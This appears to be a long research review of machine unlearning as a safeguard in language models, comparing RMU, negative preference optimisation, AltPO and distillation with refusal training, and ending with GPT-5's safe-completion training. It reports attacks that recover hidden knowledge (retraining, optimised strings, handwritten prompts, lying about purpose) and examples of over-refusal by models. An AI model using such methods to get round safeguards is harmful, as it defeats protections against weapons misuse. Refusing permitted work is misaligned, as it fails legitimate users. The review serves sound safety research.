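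This is the unlearning equivalent of over-refusal, and it's harder to work around. A student who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question or explain its purpose, but neither helps if the model can no longer process the subject. The damage also seems to spread further for some subjects than for others. In side experiments on Zephyr, unlearning economics lowered accuracy in econometrics, a neighbouring subject, by four points, whereas unlearning international and professional law lowered accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%.

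Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. Li and colleagues think unlearning suits biology better than cybersecurity, where defenders need most of what attackers know.

The team also offered evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right option out of a model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B with one question from each subject. The attack got past the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

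The WMDP paper says that because RMU changes only three layers, it perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it. When the researchers retrained an unlearned model on the hazardous cybersecurity texts, its performance came back. They considered this outside the purpose of RMU, which was meant to protect models whose weights stay private. The result is also hard to interpret, because the texts contained the relevant material and the model may have learned it again from scratch.

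### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. They begin with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, nothing in the finished weights should indicate which of the two worlds the model came from. With $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

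$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model. The usual alternative is to compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the material, but this is too expensive for large models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that evaluations therefore rely on proxies and don't verify true removal. Deeb and Roger also use a proxy, but it is more demanding than a benchmark score.

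The researchers collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. One of their sets consists of dates of twentieth-century events. Relearning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If the model can give the second date after retraining, the date must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to produce such answers.

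Besides the dates, they used groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap and a reduced version of WMDP. To make the WMDP facts independent, they cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. In each experiment, they retrained the model, usually Llama 3 8B, on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a term that protects other knowledge) and training on incorrect answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that it reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

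They then compared the unlearned model with the original after both had gone through the same retraining:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on held-out facts, after retraining}}$$

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method, so none came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts. The ratio doesn't subtract correct guesses, so it slightly overstates recovery. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 52.8%, which is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the original score.

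Making the unlearning stronger didn't prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the set of dates until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought the held-out dates back. RMU therefore failed here even without the usual constraint on unlearning, which is that developers must limit its strength to protect the rest of the model.

A fourth set, made up of invented people with random birth years, gave a different result. The researchers first taught the model this information through fine-tuning. After unlearning, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers were below 35%. Guessing is right a quarter of the time, so those two methods may have removed most of this information. An earlier version of the paper had reported that these birthdays were recoverable as well. A reviewer's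 question led the researchers to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fixing this changed the result.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the knowledge it adds easy to remove. They have only one dataset of facts added this way, so this isn't certain. But if they are right, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, as TOFU does with its fictional authors, make unlearning look more reliable than it is for hazardous knowledge, which comes from pretraining.

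The researchers also checked the test itself. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, so retraining alone revealed little about the answers. They then built a model that they knew still contained the facts, by teaching it birthdays in the first half of its layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%.

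A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because if a method hid every fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not reveal the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill like programming, and much of the danger in cybersecurity lies in skills. Deeb and Roger also point out that safety may not require removal, since it could be enough to make knowledge very hard to reach. But refusal training also makes knowledge harder to reach, so the case for unlearning then depends on evidence that it does this better.

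### Unlearning and refusal training side by side

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton University compared unlearning with refusal training. They studied versions of Zephyr-7B trained on the same hazardous subjects with RMU, negative preference optimisation (another unlearning method) or refusal training, which raised the probability of a refusal relative to the correct answer. They then tried several ways of recovering the knowledge, all of which assumed full access to the model's weights and internal activity.

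The first three rows below give accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The third row gives each model's highest score in the main set of recovery tests.

| | Original | RMU | Negative preference optimisation | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from internal activity | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Highest score after recovery | – | 64.7% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
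| MMLU after training | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Refusal training lowered the WMDP score as much as unlearning did. The researchers had tried to prevent this by recording the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer. A low WMDP score therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or learned to refuse.

Unlearning did better than refusal training when the researchers tried to read answers out of the models' internal activity. They got the right answer from the refusal-trained model about half the time but from the RMU model only slightly more often than chance, which agrees with Li and colleagues' probe results. But RMU works by scrambling activations, so a method that reads activations should be expected to find little. Deeb and Roger note that probes aren't powerful enough to detect information that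 remains in the weights.

The other recovery tests don't consistently favour unlearning. They recovered all the hazardous knowledge from the RMU model, which had resisted the probes best, and somewhat less from the refusal-trained model. Negative preference optimisation was the most resistant of the three, but it lowered the MMLU score by six points. After more retraining, on material that did not contain the answers, all three models returned to the original score. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning, like refusal training, largely obscures knowledge, and they question whether it has any advantage.

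Li and colleagues designed RMU to defend against a persistent user who has only a chat window and so can't retrain the model or alter its internal activity. But Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people got past RMU with handwritten prompts, although it had resisted many automated attacks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages.

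### Can a test put the knowledge back?

These results depend on the assumption that a recovery test finds knowledge already in the model and doesn't supply it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption.

Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so its training data couldn't have included TOFU's invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of those questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Since the authors are fictional and unrelated to each other, the model must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

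They also questioned one of the tests by Łucki and colleagues, which used an optimised string of 100 tokens to bring back answers. In principle, the string could encode the answers itself. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can carry roughly $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits, and specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes around $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits.

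This shows only that a string can hold enough information to inject the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues fitted their string on six questions, which can't have contained the answers to more than a thousand others. Feng and colleagues used a string to raise the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8%, but they made that string with the help of a copy of the model trained on the test answers. Their result shows that a test of this kind can inject knowledge, but it doesn't establish that Łucki and colleagues' test did.

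Their point about the format of the test is harder to answer. The string that nearly restored the original accuracy when the model chose a letter made little difference when the researchers scored the full text of each answer. Retraining also tended to work faster when its format matched the format used for unlearning. Apparent recovery of knowledge may therefore mean only that a model can pick the right letter again, which is less worrying than being able to explain a procedure. Likewise, a fall in multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to explain one. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and resemble the way people will actually use the model.

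The objection is weaker against Deeb and Roger's results. Their facts were independent by design, their birthday control showed little gain from retraining alone, and their recovery rate compares two models that went through the same retraining. But they report that control only for the birthdays, and WMDP questions could contain regularities like those Feng and colleagues found in TOFU. A model that had never seen the hazardous material would be a better control, and filtering the data before training is one way to get it.

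### Later audits and attempts at repair

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader audit of six unlearning methods. They tried to draw out forgotten material with five kinds of prompt and a technique that alters the model's internal activity. The audit tested knowledge of real celebrities, Harry Potter and the fictitious authors in TOFU, so it bears on hazardous knowledge only indirectly. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it contained.

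One of the six methods trains the model to answer "I don't know", so it is effectively refusal training. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B for 30 well-known people. The score fell from 0.79 to 0.46, and the most effective audit brought it back to 0.81. Gradient ascent, which doesn't train the model to give a set reply, lowered the score for the same people further, to 0.27, and the best audit raised it only to 0.54.

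On questions about TOFU's invented authors, the audits raised scores by at most about 0.1, whichever method the researchers had used. This fits the suspicion that unlearning works better on facts a model learned in fine-tuning. But the audit's measurements are rough. Every unlearned version of Phi-3-mini, another small model, scored higher on the celebrity questions than the original did, even before any attempt at recovery. Either unlearning had failed completely there, or overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure of knowledge. The question sets were also small, and one had only 16 questions.

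*Unlearning in LLMs*, a January 2026 survey, similarly finds that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods give up some practicality, completeness or robustness. Two newer methods try to reduce these trade-offs.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) presents UNDO, which follows ordinary unlearning with distillation. A student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model that has already undergone unlearning with RMU or a similar method. The student starts from weights that the researchers have damaged with random noise, which weakens any hazardous knowledge left in them. Because the teacher's outputs no longer show that knowledge, the student should regain general abilities without regaining the hazardous knowledge.

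This addresses the failure that Deeb and Roger found, because a model can't pass on hidden knowledge through outputs that don't reveal it. UNDO held up better than earlier methods built to resist retraining at every attack strength tested. It also replaces an open-ended instruction to forget with a definite target, the teacher's outputs, at least in the stage that rebuilds the model.

The drawback of distillation is that it takes considerably more computing than fine-tuning methods like RMU, which need only a few hundred updates. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could run unlearning first with little extra computing, and this may be the most practical use of the method. For a company's largest model, which has no bigger teacher, all the computing for distillation would be additional.

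*Distinguishable Deletion*, the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, combines erasure with refusal. The researchers argue that each approach lacks what the other provides: deletion leaves the model without a coherent reply, and refusal leaves the knowledge in place. Their method relies on a quantity called free energy, which they calculate from the raw scores $z_\theta$ that the model gives to possible next tokens:

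$$E_\theta(x, y^{<i}) = -T \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_\theta(v \mid x,\, y^{<i})/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant. With $T = 1$, the sum is the denominator of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If at least one token has a high score, the energy is low, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has an answer. High energy suggests that it has none and is choosing words roughly at random.

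They used this measure to examine earlier deletion methods and found that even the best one barely affected some questions and pushed others much too far. Their own method trains the model so that unlearned and retained questions fall on opposite sides of an energy boundary. The system then computes the energy of each prompt and refuses if it falls on the unlearned side, so the user gets a sensible reply instead of gibberish. Across TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, MUSE, the researchers report average gains over existing methods of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models.

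Energy isn't a perfect measure of knowledge, though. Adding the same number to every token's score changes the energy but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model's energy could in principle rise without any change in its answers. Good benchmark scores don't prove that the knowledge is gone either, since plain refusal training also did well on WMDP. The refusal step also runs outside the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave it out. They are then limited only by whatever knowledge the training erased.

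## A critique of unlearning: why a specified reply may be easier to train

Some of the newer methods tested on WMDP train the model to forget and also give it a target output, such as a teacher's outputs to imitate or a refusal. One critique of unlearning describes the lack of a specified reply as a basic weakness of the approach, and raises two further objections that no improvement in training would remove.

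The dual-use argument is that most capabilities serve both good and bad ends, so a developer can't delete the bad use and keep the good one. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand how attackers exploit insecure code. The understanding of emotions that lets a model help someone through a crisis could also help it manipulate them. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately is dual-use.

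The re-derivation argument is that deleting a fact achieves little if the model can infer it from facts that remain. For example, a model that retains the facts that zebras are mammals and that mammals are animals can still infer that zebras are animals after that fact is deleted.

The missing-target argument underlies the claim that labs prefer refusals and safe completions because a stated reply is easier to train. The instruction "answer A" specifies which words should become likely, whereas "unlearn A" rules out one answer without specifying what the model should output instead. This is the most tentative of the three arguments. It fits gradient ascent best and may not describe newer methods accurately, and its explanation of the labs' preference is a guess.

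### Gradient ascent has nowhere to stop

The missing-target argument can be checked with a little calculus. Take one question and one token of its answer, A, to which the model gives probability $p$. Supervised training minimises the loss $-\log p$. The derivative with respect to $z$, the raw score the model gives A, shows how hard training pushes on that score:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\bigl(-\log p\bigr) = -(1-p)$$

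Each training step moves against the derivative, so it raises the score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.10 at $p = 0.9$, and it approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1. The end point is also completely specified, because if A has all the probability, every other token has none.

Gradient ascent maximises the same loss, which is equivalent to minimising $\log p$. The push on the answer's score has the same size as before but the opposite sign, so it lowers the score. The strength of this push is 0.10 when the model is nearly certain of the answer ($p = 0.9$) and about ten times greater, at 0.99, when the model has almost stopped giving it ($p = 0.01$).

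It also has no minimum. $\log p$ is about $-0.1$ at $p = 0.9$, $-4.6$ at $p = 0.01$ and $-9.2$ at $p = 0.0001$, and it keeps falling without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Making the answer a hundred times rarer always gives the same improvement, even when the answer was already too rare for any user to see.

This loss doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. If the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss is the same however the freed 0.89 is divided among the other 31,999 tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary. If training could adjust the scores directly, each step would raise the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives would gain most. One of these might be a synonym for A, in which case the model would still reveal the fact. In a real network the outcome is harder to predict, because the same weights produce the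 scores for every token in every sentence, and sharply lowering one answer's probability disrupts the model's predictions for unrelated text.

An answer also contains words that don't carry the fact to be unlearned. One of TOFU's answers is that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Only "Historical Fiction" reveals her genre, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including ordinary phrases that the model needs elsewhere. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) argues for unlearning only the words that carry the fact.

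Experimental results are consistent with the calculus. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. They tested gradient ascent, two variants that also protect other knowledge, and training on "I don't know" answers. Some models started producing gibberish after two passes through the material. For example, one model's answer to a question about an author's plans described a successful series "behind running running running".

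Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this failure catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent on the smallest TOFU task, the model forgot best at the sixth training step, then got drastically worse at both forgetting and everything else. A developer could stop training at the best step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in which step that is.

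### Weakening the push

Zhang and colleagues' answer was negative preference optimisation, the method that later resisted recovery best in Łucki and colleagues' comparison. It adapts a technique for training on pairs of replies, direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In unlearning there is a reply to reject but none to prefer, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half. The loss is

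$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the unwanted answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the unwanted answer becomes unlikely, the fraction approaches zero and so does the loss, which can't go any lower. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

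$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows the push on the score of a single token that had a probability of 0.9 before unlearning, with $\beta = 1$.

| Probability of A now | Supervised training on A | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
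| 0.9 | 0.10 up | 0.10 down | 0.10 down |
| 0.01 | 0.99 up | 0.99 down | 0.02 down |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 up | 1.00 down | 0.0002 down |

In between, the new method's push rises to a peak of about 0.37 when the probability is near 0.4, so it is strongest while the model still has something to forget. This depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push at a probability of 0.01 would still be 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method reduces to gradient ascent.

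Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a simple two-way classifier, their method moves the weights away from the original model far more slowly than gradient ascent does. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the classifier has at least as many weights as there are examples to forget, and that the examples overlap little. The slower drift gives the developer much more time to stop training.

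Zhang and colleagues' method did much better on TOFU than its predecessors. Maini and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. For each question, they compute the probability each model gives to several wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one, then test statistically whether the two models' ratios differ. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test detected no significant difference. None of their four methods exceeded 0.05 on the smallest task, and on the larger ones the models that scored well had become unusable. When there were 20 authors to forget, Zhang and colleagues' method, combined with a term for retaining other knowledge, was the only one they tested that exceeded 0.05 and kept most of the model's general ability.

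Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that increasing the weight of that retain term from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as the model's general ability, although a further increase to 5 made forgetting worse. They suspect that the retained examples preserve the general form of an answer, so that the other term acts mainly on the facts. If so, positive examples help with forgetting even when they come from different questions, which gives some support to the missing-target argument.

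### Supplying a reply

Negative preference optimisation removes the endless push but still doesn't specify a reply. The simplest remedy is to supply one. In Maini and colleagues' version, the developer replaces each answer to be forgotten with one of a hundred ways of saying "I don't know" and then minimises

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R, w) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w)$$

Both terms are ordinary supervised losses with weights $w$, one on the examples to retain and the other on the rewritten ones. Each has a lower bound and a specified reply. Even so, this method was among the four that failed the test. A clear target is easy to learn, but apparently just as easy to learn too widely, since Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know."

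Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, blame the choice of target. A stock phrase is very different from what the model would otherwise write, so teaching it may require large changes to the weights. Their method, AltPO, asks the model itself to invent plausible but wrong answers to each question, for example a different genre for a novelist. It then restores the half of the preference loss that Zhang and colleagues had dropped:

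$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{alt}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{alt}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the invented answer, and $y_f$ is the one to forget. Training raises the probability of $y_{\text{alt}}$ relative to that of $y_f$, so the probability that $y_f$ loses can now move to a specified answer. AltPO also has a term that protects the retained answers, as do the other methods in the comparison below except the retrained model.

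Mekala and colleagues noticed that TOFU's test of forgetting measures only the probabilities of prepared sentences, not what the model writes. They added a score, assigned by another language model, for whether replies to the forgotten questions are sensible and consistent with the question. The table below shows their results for forgetting 20 authors. A good method should come close to the retrained model in every column.

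| Method | Forgetting (p-value) | Sensible replies | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Preference training on "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Model retrained without the authors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

Negative preference optimisation forgets nearly as well as AltPO, but most of its replies make no sense. This illustrates the missing-target argument, since the two methods differ mainly in whether the forgotten questions come with a reply to prefer. AltPO doesn't always produce the most sensible replies, though. With only two authors to forget, it scored 0.83 on this measure, while the "I don't know" method scored 1.0.

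AltPO's drawback is that it trains a model to state falsehoods. This is harmless when the falsehood is an imaginary novelist's birthplace, but a fluent false answer about a medicine might do harm. Mekala and colleagues use several invented answers per question so that the model doesn't become confident in any one of them, and they suggest filtering out low-confidence replies.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, go further and pair each item to be forgotten with a chain of reasoning and a polite refusal, both written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They train on these while also running gradient ascent on the original text. When they removed the written targets, the scores for both unlearning and retained ability fell to nearly zero. When they kept the refusals but removed the reasoning, the unlearning score rose from about 7 out of 10 to about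 9, but the retained-ability score fell from between 4 and 5 to below 3. The model had learned to refuse but not when to refuse, much like the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings.

These scores are weak evidence about forgetting. A DeepSeek model also judged the replies, and the unlearning score rewards helpful refusals, so a model that has kept all its knowledge could score well. The scale for retained ability looks unreliable too. On the biology test, a model unlearned with RMU averaged about 6.5 and the original about 4.2, although unlearning is very unlikely to have added ability.

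### How far the missing-target argument reaches

The argument is right about plain gradient ascent. The loss has no minimum, pushes hardest when there is least left to remove, and doesn't specify what the model should reply instead. Negative preference optimisation fixes the first two problems but not the third. Methods that supply a reply fix all three, and RMU avoids the first by giving the model's internal activity a fixed target. So the argument isn't an objection to unlearning in general.

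But training a model to give a specified reply, such as "I don't know", is close to refusal training and may leave the knowledge in place. Liao and colleagues kept gradient ascent in their method because they doubted that learning a new reply removes the old knowledge. The reply is easy to specify, but the part of the training meant to erase the knowledge is still open-ended.

Under the strict definition, unlearning has an exact target, the model retrained without the material, but in practice nobody has that model. Yoon and colleagues point out that it might answer confidently from whatever evidence remained in its training data, rather than refuse or be uncertain. Both "I don't know" and an invented answer are therefore guesses at how it would behave, and either may be wrong. In a small synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues were able to train the retrained model for comparison. Two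 of their methods used a coin flip as the target, the equivalent of "I don't know". Preference training towards the coin flip came close to matching the retrained model on the forgotten examples. Ordinary supervised training towards it was the only method that didn't, so the result depends on the loss as well as the target.

A specified reply is therefore easier to train, because the training is more stable and the output more fluent. That alone can't explain why labs prefer refusals, because they could supply a reply and call the result unlearning. A bigger reason is probably that it is hard to decide what a model should forget and to keep it forgotten.

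### Deciding what to forget

The dual-use argument applies whichever loss function a developer uses. Barez and colleagues rank the targets of unlearning roughly by difficulty. Removing the effect of particular training examples is relatively straightforward. General knowledge is harder to remove because it may come from many documents. The hardest target is knowledge that is dangerous only in some users' hands or in combination with other abilities. Weapons-related biology and cybersecurity mostly fall into this last group.

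Another argument for refusals is that removing hazardous knowledge can weaken a model's own safeguards. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to spot one in code it is writing, or to recognise that a request is dangerous. A model trained to refuse keeps this knowledge and uses it to judge which requests to refuse.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that whether someone can produce a toxic molecule depends on what they already know as well as on the model. Someone who has most of what they need might lack only an ordinary detail about one chemical reaction, which the model would give to any student. Unlearning can't remove every detail that might complete somebody's plan. The paper compares models to personal computers, which nobody has managed to design to run every program except the harmful ones. Simpler machines, such as toasters, can't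 help design a weapon because they can do very little.

This argument shows only that deleting knowledge has drawbacks, and their severity varies. The same paper acknowledges that removing some training data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, may make sense because its potential for harm is so high. Deletion can do more collateral damage when hazardous and harmless knowledge are closely related. In Li and colleagues' experiments with RMU, their small model lost almost all its knowledge of virology along with the hazardous material.

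Refusal training also has a dual-use problem, as the over-refusals in biology show. Its advantage is that the model decides whether to help after receiving the request, so the decision can depend on how the user phrased it and what they said earlier. A developer can also lift the refusal for vetted customers, whereas unlearning removes the knowledge in advance for every user. The weakness of refusal training is that a user can lie about their purpose to obtain knowledge the model still has, which wouldn't work if the model had really lost it.

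### Knowledge a model can work out again

If A and B imply C, a developer who wants to remove C from a model has three options. One is to delete A or B as well, which removes more than intended. Another is to damage the model's ability to reason, which makes it useless. The third is to make reasoning fail only for this combination. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules over ones with arbitrary exceptions, so such an exception would probably either be shallow and easy to get around or impair other reasoning.

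*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a high-school chemistry curriculum, which can be used to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A model could still derive the formulas after they were deleted, and deleting high-school chemistry as well would be far too broad. The paper adds that a formula is not enough to make the substance.

Even training from scratch without the material doesn't solve this. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with permissive licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. This model is what perfect unlearning of the excluded pictures would produce, yet it doesn't do what a copyright holder, or somebody worried about weapons, would want.

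The user can also supply the missing premise. The paper cites research by Shumailov and colleagues on "ununlearning", in which information in the conversation restores what the developer removed and the model reasons with it as if it had never been removed. WMDP's multiple-choice format doesn't test for this. In such a case the danger may come from the model's general ability to understand and apply a technical text, which no developer would want to delete.

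How much re-derivation matters depends on how well the model reasons. Suppose recovering a deleted procedure takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It would succeed in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in about 90%. Real errors aren't independent, and an experiment can reveal a mistake that reasoning alone would miss, but better reasoning still makes recovery more likely. Unlearning that holds for today's model may therefore protect less in a successor that reasons better, even if the successor has the same gaps in its knowledge.

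Some knowledge can't be derived by reasoning, such as an arbitrary number, a name or the result of an unpublished experiment, and much practical laboratory knowledge may be of this kind. Current unlearning methods also fail without re-derivation. In Deeb and Roger's tests, models recovered facts that can't be worked out from one another, so the methods had failed at the easier task of deleting isolated facts.

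### Private data and isolated facts

Both arguments are much weaker when the target is a private record. A person's address has little dual use in a chatbot, and it can't be inferred from the other information in the model. Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance unlearning's "most viable application" because the developer can identify the particular data to remove.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, think that removing the influence of a given set of examples should be called "untraining", and that "unlearning" should mean removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Deleting somebody's records is untraining, while removing the ability to help with a weapon is unlearning, where the examples show only part of what has to be removed. They argue that without this distinction, researchers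 compare methods by the wrong measures and can mistake success at one task for progress on the other.

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with private individuals in mind, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article who wants a model to forget them. It is hard to say what forgetting a former president would mean, whereas a person who appears only a few times in the training data should be easier to remove without wider damage. But when they tested unlearning on invented authors, even facts about these people were entangled with related facts. In one run, as a model forgot ten of the invented authors, its answers about the others got worse quickly and its answers about real authors got worse more slowly, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

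California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, with a possible extension, and retraining a large model for each request would be too expensive. Cheaper methods usually make the model somewhat less capable each time, and Barez and colleagues warn that these losses accumulate over successive requests. The developer also has to find every copy of the data and decide what belongs to the person. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* asks whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photographs or pictures where the person is only in the background.

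Removing the data may be enough if the person objects that the company used it without consent, but not if they want the model never to reveal the information. A model can still produce a deleted phone number by chance, or infer someone's state of health from details in the prompt and from what it learned about similar people. To prevent this, the developer would also have to control the model's output, for instance with a filter, and the filter may need to keep a copy of the information the person asked the company to delete.

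## GPT-5: training for safe answers instead of refusals

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched from refusal training to safe-completion training, which rewards a model for helping as far as the safety policy allows. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI introduce the method with the two prompts about igniting fireworks that o3 treated differently. Both ask for the same technical figures, but one reads like a problem from an engineering course and the other, which begins "Tell me how to", sounds more like a plan.

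o3's chain of thought described the first request as a technical calculation, and o3 gave a complete answer with figures and recommended parts. For the second request, the chain of thought cited a rule against instructions for weapons and concluded that it applied, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The information was equally dangerous in both cases. The responses differed because of what the wording suggested about the person asking, which a user can easily change.

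GPT-5's reasoning model withheld the figures when given the more matter-of-fact prompt. It explained that they could enable unsafe use, referred the user to safety standards for professional displays and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A licensed pyrotechnician would probably have preferred o3's answer, although the data sheets contain the information they need. Yuan and colleagues don't show GPT-5's reply to the other prompt, so the example is stronger evidence of o3's inconsistency than of GPT-5's consistency.

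### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI first had to replace its old policy on illicit behaviour, under which models judged the request. Yuan and colleagues think that policy suited early models such as GPT-4, which didn't reason before replying, but wastes newer models' ability to handle requests with more nuance.

Under the new policy, OpenAI judges the reply by whether it gives "meaningful facilitation" of a harmful act. It considers several dimensions, including step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with generating ideas. Troubleshooting probably needs a separate mention because a short, innocuous-looking correction can be all that someone needs to fix a failed attempt. For requests close to the limit, OpenAI added a category called "allowed (with restrictions)", in which the model may give summaries and general good practice, such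 as the overview of car thieves' methods.

The model should still refuse a user who announces a plan to do harm, but a user who gives an innocent reason, or none, gets only the overview. This reduces the benefit of lying. Under the old policy, hiding a bad purpose could turn a refusal into a complete answer, as it might have done with o3 and the fireworks, but now it should get the user an overview at most. Experts with a legitimate need for detail also get only the overview.

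### Three kinds of reply

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, and it closely follows deliberative alignment. The main change is in the instruction that accompanies the policy while a model writes the training examples. Previously it told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Now it tells the model to choose between

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't rule it out, in which case the reply stays general and leaves out operational detail;
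- a refusal with redirection, if the model can't safely help even in part, with a short reason and some constructive alternatives.

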